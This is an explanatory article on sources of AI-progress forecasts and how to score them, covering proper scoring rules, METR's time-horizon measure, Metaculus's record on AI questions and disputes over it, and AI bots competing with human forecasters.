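# Where forecasts of AI progress come from and how reliable each source is

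## What counts as a forecast about AI, and how it is scored

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, by what date, and with what effect on the economy or public safety. Governments use them to time regulation, companies to size data centres, and researchers to choose which risks to work on first. Some forecasters give a date or a probability in answer to a set question on a website, in a tournament or in a survey. Other people don't set out to forecast, but their decisions depend on what they expect from AI. A lender who lends money for thirty years and a ministry that budgets for retraining both act on some view of where the technology is heading, and an outsider can try to infer that view.

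How much trust a source of AI forecasts deserves depends on its record, and establishing that record requires a method for comparing forecasts with outcomes. Statisticians and meteorologists developed much of this method for weather forecasts from 1950 onwards. It applies to AI with little change, but few AI questions have resolved so far, and the tests used to measure AI progress can stop being informative while a question is still open.

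### Explicit and implicit forecasts

An explicit forecast is a stated probability, number or date for a defined event, with a rule for deciding the outcome. In a typical example, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus give a probability distribution over dates for when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system.

An implicit forecast is an expectation that an observer infers from a price, plan, rule or remark that somebody made for another purpose. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one such plan by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the building of its own successors. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI fits two years of research progress into one. By the time it reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its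 models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

Companies seldom prepare for what they think is impossible, so the plan suggests that Anthropic gives the event some real probability. But readers can't tell from the plan whether that probability is 15% or 90%, and it gives no date. Anthropic may also have written it with regulators, customers or its own staff in mind. Other implicit forecasts are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Bond yields, for instance, respond to inflation as well as to expected growth from AI. Still, the people behind implicit forecasts have committed money or effort based on what they expect, which few survey respondents do.

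### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution rule, which is the written rule that decides how the question came out. Much public talk about AI lacks at least one of these. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several recent warnings. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. That remark has a deadline, but its event is only partly defined, since "very large" is open to argument, and it gives no numerical probability. One reader may take "reasonable" to mean 10% and another 40%. If neither event happens within the six months, the forecast scores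 very well under the first reading and only moderately under the second. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, named 2027 as the year of an "intelligence explosion" but gave neither a probability nor a test for telling whether one had begun.

Either man may turn out to be right. But if nothing dramatic has happened by the summer of 2027, people could still argue about whether Christiano was wrong, because a "reasonable chance" of something happening leaves open that it won't.

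The resolution rule causes a good deal of trouble in practice, though it looks more like a formality than the other ingredients do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the headline score on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that this figure came from a harness (the software that surrounds a model during a test) that rival developers could not use. The same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's neutral harness. Suppose forecasters had been asked whether any model would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Both "yes" and "no" would be defensible answers, so forecasters who agreed perfectly about the technology could end up with opposite scores.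 A careful question writer names the harness and the body that runs the test, and says what happens if either changes.

### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the stated probability of "yes" and let $o$ be the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two commonest scores go back to the early 1950s, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out:

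$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = \ln p \ \text{ if the event happens,} \quad \ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it does not}$$

A lower Brier score is better, and it runs from 0 to 1. The log score in this form is 0 for a perfect forecast and grows more negative as the forecast gets worse. (Many statisticians flip its sign so that lower is better there too.)

Take an invented forecaster, Clara, who answers five questions in January about the year ahead.

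| Question | Clara's probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab releases a new flagship model by June | 90% | Yes | 0.010 | −0.105 |
| The top score on a maths benchmark passes 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.090 | −0.357 |
| Parliament passes an AI bill | 40% | No | 0.160 | −0.511 |
| A chip export rule lapses | 20% | No | 0.040 | −0.223 |
| An open-weight model tops a named leaderboard | 95% | No | 0.903 | −2.996 |
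| Average | | | 0.241 | −0.838 |

Someone with no opinion who said 50% to all five would have earned 0.25 on the Brier score and −0.693 on the log score. Clara did slightly better than that by the Brier score but clearly worse by the log score. The scores disagree because of the fifth question. If she had said 99% there instead of 95%, her Brier score on that question would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.98, while her log score would have dropped from −3.0 to −4.6. At 100%, her log score would have been minus infinity. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes the general point that the ranking of imperfect forecasts depends on the scoring rule. The choice of rule should depend on how the forecast will be used. A planner who would suffer badly if an event forecast as impossible happened has reason to prefer the log score.

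Many AI questions want a number or a date, and for those the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gives it as

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to an answer of $z$ or lower, and $y$ is the true answer. The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ equals 1 when the true answer is $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. At each value of $z$, the expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the question "will the answer be $z$ or lower?", and the CRPS adds up these scores across all values of $z$.

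If a forecaster names one value with no spread, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the truth, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes. A forecast of 2035 for an event that arrives in 2038 scores 3 years. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly from 2030 to 2040 has the same central guess but scores about 1.7 years. If the event had come in exactly 2035, the single-year forecast would have scored 0 and the spread one about 0.8 years.

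In an analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus rescaled the range of each numerical question to run from 0 to 1, so that CRPS values and Brier scores were roughly comparable. It also averaged each score over time, because its users revise their answers. If a question was open for three months, a forecast that stood for two of them counts for two thirds of the score, and a last-minute revision counts for very little, however accurate it is.

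### Why these rules reward honesty

All three rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose Clara believes that an event has probability $q$, and she reports $p$. By her own lights, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on what she reports. The first is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than her true belief makes her expected score worse. For the log score, the expected value is $q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Setting its slope to zero gives $q/p=(1-q)/(1-p)$, which again holds only at $p=q$.

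Many scores that look sensible fail this test, including the plain distance $|p-o|$. If Clara's belief is 70%, her expected score is 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. Since a smaller distance is better, she can improve her expected score by claiming to be certain. Counting "correct calls" has a similar defect, since it treats 51% and 99% alike. For this reason, *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) calls a proper rule critical for any ranking of forecasters.

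A proper scoring rule guarantees honest answers only when a forecaster wants the best possible expected score. If a tournament gives a prize only to first place, a forecaster in the middle of the field may do better by submitting extreme forecasts they don't believe and hoping to get lucky.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good score depends on two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

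In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 30 resolve "yes". Ines forecasts 30% for every question. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help identify which 30 events will happen. Her average Brier score is 0.21. Tom forecasts 55% for each of the 30 events that happen and 45% for each of the 70 that don't. His forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, but his calibration is poor because his "55%" events always happen and his "45%" events never do. His average Brier score is 0.2025.

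The scores are nearly the same and the faults are opposite. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) notes that, in principle, any proper score splits into parts that pull them apart. For the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

where reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, resolution is the credit for discrimination, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen (here $0.3\times0.7=0.21$). Ines has 0 for reliability and 0 for resolution. Tom has a penalty of 0.2025 and a credit of 0.21.

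Tom is more useful because anyone who notices his habit can read his 55% as near certainty, while no adjustment will make Ines's forecasts informative. So when a forecasting platform advertises good calibration on AI questions, its forecasters may know nothing beyond the overall rate at which such events happen.

### Baselines and difficult questions

A Brier score of 0.21 means little unless one knows what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Metaculus points out that probabilities picked at random score 0.33 on average, which is worse than always answering 50%, since lower scores are better.

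Beating 50% is a low bar for many questions. If only one AI bill in twenty becomes law, a person who says 5% to each bill earns 0.0475. A political analyst with a score of 0.10 on those bills has comfortably beaten the coin and lost badly to the person with one number. Statisticians express the comparison as a skill score, the relative gain over a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}$$

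The analyst's skill is 60% against the coin and minus 111% against the 5% rule. For numerical questions about AI, the useful baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". The second is hard to beat because several measures of AI have grown exponentially for years. A forecast that matches the trend line has no skill against that baseline, however much work went into it.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The term $q(1-q)$ in the proof above is the score that remains even when a forecaster knows the exact odds. It is 0.09 when the odds are 10%, 0.21 at 30%, 0.24 at 40% and 0.25 at 50%. On questions whose real odds all lie between 40% and 60%, a forecaster who knows the exact odds scores between 0.24 and 0.25, barely better than someone who answers 50% every time. Metaculus used this argument to defend its score of 0.207 on yes-or-no AI questions. Even a forecaster who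 knew the exact odds would score worse than that on questions with odds between 30% and 70%. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a skilled forecaster can get an unimpressive score, not that the Metaculus forecasts were skilled.

People who write forecasting questions tend to pick ones whose answers are in doubt, because few people are interested in forecasting the obvious. Comparing two sources' average scores is therefore nearly useless unless both answered the same questions.

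### Why records on AI are thin

How many resolved questions does it take to tell a good forecaster from a fair one? Suppose one forecaster's calls prove right 70% of the time in the long run and another's 80%. With $n$ independent questions and a hit rate near 75%, the 95% margin of error on the observed rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{n}}$$

The margin of error on a forecaster's accuracy falls to about ten percentage points at around 75 questions. That is the gap between a forecaster who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the better forecaster's accuracy is above 70% takes about 150 questions. On a set of 20, the 70% forecaster will get 16 or more right about one time in four and look as accurate as the better one. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) warns that average scores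 also carry large uncertainty when the set of forecasts is small.

Seventy-five questions may not sound like many. The trouble is the word "independent". A single strong model release can settle a question about a maths benchmark, another about coding and a third about a company's revenue, all in the same direction. Someone who expected fast progress then collects three successes from one correct belief. If every pair of questions has correlation $r$, then $n$ questions carry as much information as

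$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average: each pair of correlated questions adds a shared error that does not cancel. With 60 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is $60/6.9$, or about 9.

Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows. At a correlation of 0.1, even ten thousand questions are equivalent to fewer than 10 independent ones. An effective number of 75 requires a correlation below about 0.013, and at 0.01 it takes nearly 300 questions. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI questions, and it surely differs between a set that is all benchmarks and a set that mixes benchmarks with lawsuits and export rules. But 0.1 is a modest guess for questions that share a cause as large as the pace of AI progress.

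In defence of its record, Metaculus simulated its 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions and found that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done worse than the real one nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed that each question resolved independently. If the outcomes were positively correlated, the spread of possible scores would be wider, making it harder to conclude from the record that the crowd forecasts well or badly.

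The forecasts that matter most to governments concern events a decade or more away, so they have no scores yet. The existing record covers shorter-term and narrower questions about topics such as funding, benchmark results and laws. Metaculus cautions that a good record across all these questions does not guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question.

### Benchmarks and METR's time horizon

Many explicit forecasts about AI capability are resolved by benchmark scores, but an ordinary benchmark is useful only for a limited time. Scores start low, climb, and then saturate, meaning they bunch up near 100% and stop separating one model from the next. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a hard test with questions from chemistry to law, the best model at release scored 13.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Understanding AI adds that scores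 on different benchmarks have no common unit. Nobody can say how much harder HLE is than its predecessor MMLU, so it is difficult to draw a long trend.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a way round this by measuring tasks in human working time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some it has to rely on expert estimates instead. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

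$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is $h$, because the formula gives exactly one half when $t=h$. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasters could then extend that trend and use it as a baseline for judging other forecasts.

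The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work unattended; the models usually finish faster than the humans. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds across two-hour tasks as a group, but its odds on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the human times come from people new to the problem. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

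The gap is also large on messy real work, though its size depends on the source. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models inside OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer. The underlying data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports that by October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. I fitted a rough logistic curve through those two points, placing each band at its geometric midpoint. It crosses 80% at about 16 minutes, in line with Naam's estimate, and 50% at a little over two hours. Because success on real tasks falls slowly with length, choosing a 50% threshold instead of 80% makes the task length AI can handle about eight times longer. In *How good are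 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

### When the yardstick fails first

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. By 2026 it was running out of the second kind. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, of which 31 took a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of those 31, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures and on statistical assumptions. In March, METR (2026) acknowledged that its results were growing more sensitive to such assumptions. It had just corrected a mistake in regularisation (a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the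 data), which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older ones. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

A hypothetical question from January 2026 might ask, "Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 24 hours before the end of the year?" The question has an event, a deadline and a respected body to settle it. But the correction in March changes the scale after people have already answered, and in May METR says its measurements are unreliable across the whole range in which the answer lies. A horizon that stands at 16 hours and doubles every four months reaches 24 hours in a little over ten weeks, so models could easily cross the threshold while nobody can measure the crossing.

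On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the longer tasks, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

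A working week is about 40 hours, so the January question now seems to resolve "yes". But the figure comes from a different set of tasks from the one forecasters had in mind, so a strict reader could fairly object. The question should have specified the version of the suite and how it would resolve if METR replaced that suite.

Even within the range that METR can measure, equal steps on the scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Anyone who extends the trend line as a baseline assumes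 that past and future doublings are about equally hard, which was not true for part of the scale.

The trend looks more robust than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the human failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to four or five months of progress at the recent pace. This suggests that it is safer to ask how fast the horizon doubles than whether it will pass a given number of hours. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and this untested bias could change the doubling time too.

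## Forecasts by the Metaculus crowd

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives the example of a user putting a 10% probability on a war between the United States and China before 2035. Users stake no money but earn points under a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. They can change a forecast as often as they like while the question is open.

Metaculus combines its users' answers into a single forecast, the community prediction. For a yes-or-no question, this is the median of their probabilities, weighted toward recent answers. Suppose Ana said 20% in January, Ben said 40% in March and Chloe said 70% last week, and we give their answers made-up weights of 1, 2 and 4. The unweighted median would be 40%, but the weighted median is 70% because Chloe's answer has more than half the total weight. The weighting keeps the forecast current, but it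 also lets a small group of users who answer after a big news story move it a long way.

For questions with a numerical answer, Metaculus averages users' whole probability curves, again giving more weight to recent ones. If date questions work the same way, the headline date is where the averaged curve reaches 50%.

In 2023 the site also had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with a good record and then extremised the result, pushing it away from 50%. One common method of extremising raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). The usual argument for extremising is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so answers cautiously, which makes the median forecast too cautious.

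### The 2023 scores and the "near chance" dispute

In 2023, Metaculus scored both aggregates on all of its resolved AI questions. Lower scores are better. The 64 yes-or-no questions received 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and the 88 numerical questions received 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users.

| Question type | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 (always answer 50%) |
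| 88 numerical questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 (spread probability evenly over the range) |

The community's skill relative to these baselines is 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on numerical ones. Weighting by past performance raised skill to 27% on yes-or-no questions but lowered it to 40% on numerical ones. In the comments on the post, a Metaculus researcher attributed the drop to extremising, which worsened the community's existing overconfidence on its worst numerical questions.

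Metaculus published these figures in reply to an independent analysis from March 2023, which had described the community's yes-or-no forecasts on AI as close to random. The analysis relied on a Brier score of 0.237, near the 0.25 baseline and far worse than the community's average of 0.126 across all topics. Metaculus replied that 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions and that the full set gave 0.207. It also attributed the modest score partly to the difficulty of AI questions.

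A score of 0.207 is better than chance, but that is easy to achieve because most questions on the site resolve "no". In the sample behind the critic's analysis, about 37% of the yes-or-no AI questions resolved "yes", so answering 37% every time would have scored 0.23. On the site's main feed the rate is nearer 30%. If the 64 questions had resolved at that rate, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost exactly the community's score. The community's forecasts may therefore have contained little information beyond the overall rate at which questions resolve "yes". The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182, which is better than all of these simple rules.

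The result on numerical questions looks stronger, and Metaculus calculated that luck would close the gap to the baseline less than once in a thousand times. But the baseline is easy to beat because it spreads probability evenly across the permitted range. Suppose a question asks for the best score on a benchmark by December, the current record is 60%, and the permitted range is 0 to 100%. The baseline gives a 60% chance that the best score will be below 60%, which is impossible because a record can't go down. A forecaster who rules that out will beat the baseline comfortably. A forecast of "no change" or "the trend continues" would have been a fairer baseline, but Metaculus didn't report a score for either.

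Metaculus also had an interest in the result, since three of its employees wrote the analysis and it sells forecasts to organisations that need to trust them. One reader asked for the data and code, citing the "obvious conflict of interest". The researcher pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code privately or tidy it up and publish it. The figures could well be correct, and outsiders can recompute them, but scores from someone outside the company deserve more weight.

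### The Open Philanthropy tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a tournament of 111 questions on AI progress, with prize money to encourage careful answers. In an analysis published by Open Philanthropy (2023), Javier Prieto scored the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023, using the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

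Prieto's main measure was a modified log score, on which a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range earns zero and higher scores are better. The forecasts he studied averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of them scored above zero. He concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

That 70% is better than it sounds. Anyone who forecasts the sum of two dice with the exact odds will beat an even spread only two times in three, because a perfect forecast gives the rarer totals less probability than an even spread does. The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 is harder to explain away. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site, but Open Philanthropy found no link within the tournament between the length of that wait and the score. Questions with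 more forecasters didn't score better either, though all of them had between 25 and 100, and extra people may add little beyond the first 25. An earlier and much smaller series, with top Metaculus users and AI safety experts taking part, averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. Who the forecasters are may therefore matter more than how many there are, but 11 questions are too few to tell.

Prieto also tested for directional error, the tendency to expect too much or too little progress. For each question, he took the probability the forecast gave to a result at or below the true one, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If the crowd gave a 90% probability to scores below the one a model then reached, the value is 0.9, and the crowd expected too little progress. For an unbiased and calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

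Across all 69 questions they did. But when Open Philanthropy split the questions by subject, two opposite errors appeared:

- On benchmarks, the crowd expected too little progress.
- On computing power and on the number of research papers, it expected too much.
- On economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, it expected slightly too much, though chance could explain that.

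The errors had cancelled out in the total. When the crowd expected too much, it was often far off, with the true value more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Prieto doubted that the results show AI getting better at tests faster than people expect while its effects on the world lag behind. One of the computing measures ranked the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of papers over six months may reflect conference deadlines more than real growth. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. An earlier analysis, from 2021, had found weak signs that the crowd erred in the other direction, expecting more progress than occurred.

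It is unclear whether anyone has scored the site's AI questions separately since then, so the known record ends in mid-2023. It covers a period when most of today's AI companies and products were small or did not exist.

### Two questions about general AI

The Metaculus forecasts that journalists quote most are about general AI, and neither has resolved. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, put the easier question to the crowd in January 2020. An early version of its text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires one system that can do four things:

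- reliably pass a Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to (the Winograd Schema Challenge or something comparable);
- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
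- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A typical graduate could do all of this easily, so the bar is much lower than the phrase "general AI" suggests. A single system must have all four abilities, and it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

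The Turing test causes the most trouble. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, no longer runs, according to the 2023 essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize*. The last edition, in 2019, had no judges. Somebody would now have to organise a comparable test or argue that an existing experiment is close enough.

Metaculus has already had this problem on a smaller scale. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (Metaculus, September 2021) drew forecasts from five people, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened. A broader version, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. As of December 2024, it had closed but had not been resolved.

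People disagree about which criterion is keeping the question from resolving. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* names the Turing test as the hardest, because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. Others think AI has already passed that test. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market, cited an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5, instructed to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. According to a thin, second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested in March 2026 that only the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system. A newer model could probably do all that its predecessors did, but someone still has to test it on the game,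 and AI companies have little commercial reason to do so.

The harder question dates from August 2020 and is about the "first general AI system". Its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans" (wording that Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies from Metaculus), whereas the easier question's tasks had to be simple for a graduate. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text. It must also have general robotic abilities and score highly on tests of broad knowledge and of programming.

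The robotics condition may account for much of the delay forecasters expect before general AI. In October 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the crowd's date for general AI. The two forecasts came from different groups, one of 175 people and the other of about 1,800, so the gap is only a rough guide to the condition's effect.

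### Why the dates moved

In early 2020, the median forecast for weakly general AI was about 2050, based on some 20 forecasters. It later moved earlier, to October 2042. About a year after that, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, based on 747 forecasters. January 2026 passed with the question still unresolved, and by then the median had begun to move later, even though AI models kept improving. The table gives recent values for both questions, with the range that holds the middle half of the probability where known.

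| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
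| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. Growing pessimism about AI progress can't easily explain the whole shift, because it should also have moved the date for the harder question later. That date did move later at first, from July 2032 in August 2025 to June 2033 in October, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). But from October to July it moved eight months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved another ten months later.

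The passing of time explains more. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% probability that a weakly general system would arrive by 9 January 2026. When that date passed without a resolution, forecasters had reason to move that probability to later years, which made the median later too. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles puts about 36% of the August probability before 26 July 2026. Removing that 36% gives a new median in mid-2029, or somewhat earlier if the probability thins out towards 2030. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, which is earlier than the passing of time alone would imply, so the crowd may have become more optimistic about AI in the meantime.

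The missing Turing test fits the same pattern. A forecaster who saw models improve, but saw nobody run the test or have a model play *Montezuma's Revenge*, would reasonably make the predicted date a little later each month. The harder question was already years away, so a few months without these tests had little effect on its forecast.

Changes to how Metaculus automatically withdraws old predictions, announced in June 2025, may also have moved the median. Removing forecasts from people who no longer visit would shift it if their views differed from those of active users. The announcement came before the first date in the table, so the changes could explain the later movement only if withdrawals continued over the following months. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

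Between July and October 2026 the forecasts reversed direction, with the date for weakly general AI moving almost a year earlier and the date for general AI about two years earlier. The passage of time alone tends to push these dates later, so new information or new forecasters must explain the shift. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The page for the weakly general AI question also gained 65 comments between Metaculus's June count and the October one, more than twice the monthly rate of the previous eight months. Because recent forecasts are given more weight, an influx of excited visitors and a considered change of mind by regular users would have the same effect on the median.

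In the October forecast, Metaculus gave 23 September 2026 as the lower quartile, a month before the forecast was made, so at least a quarter of the probability lay in the past. The question resolves to the date on which a qualifying system was first publicly described, so a model already on the market could count. Some of that probability may also come from people who answered years ago and never updated their forecasts. A reader who is sure that no existing system qualifies should discard the probability on past dates, which moves the median from September 2027 to about November 2028 by the same straight-line method.

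The crowd's answers to related questions don't fit together well either. In October 2026, 357 forecasters expected superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by 28.1 months, according to Metaculus. Adding that to September 2027, the crowd's date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before its date for the first general AI system. A year earlier, the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Some of the mismatch may arise because medians of uncertain quantities don't add up exactly, and because a superintelligent program might still lack the robotic skills that general AI requires. But different people also answered each question, and the site doesn't require their forecasts to be consistent. It is safest to read each date only as a forecast of when that question's own criteria will be met.

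### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the human crowd at forecasting. Metaculus runs tournaments for automated forecasters, which it calls bots. The bots search the news, pass what they find to a language model and submit a probability. From January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom the site chooses for past accuracy and clear reasoning, answered 99 of those questions.

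Metaculus compared the professionals as a team with a team of ten bots. It picked the bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that a lucky streak on the shared ones could not earn a bot its place. For each yes-or-no question the score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{b}{h}$$

where $b$ is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and $h$ is the probability from the human team. A negative score means that the humans did better. In the spring of 2026 the average was −1.25, which means that the professionals gave about 1.3% more probability to the true outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the score had been −20.0, a human advantage of about 22%.

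The latest difference is too small to distinguish from luck. The 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the true advantage could be as large as 5% for the humans or 2% for the bots. That does not prove the teams are equal, because a study with a single question could also have found no significant difference, as a reader pointed out about an earlier round in the discussion of *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*. The teams also worked under different conditions. The professionals had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while each bot had an hour and a half.

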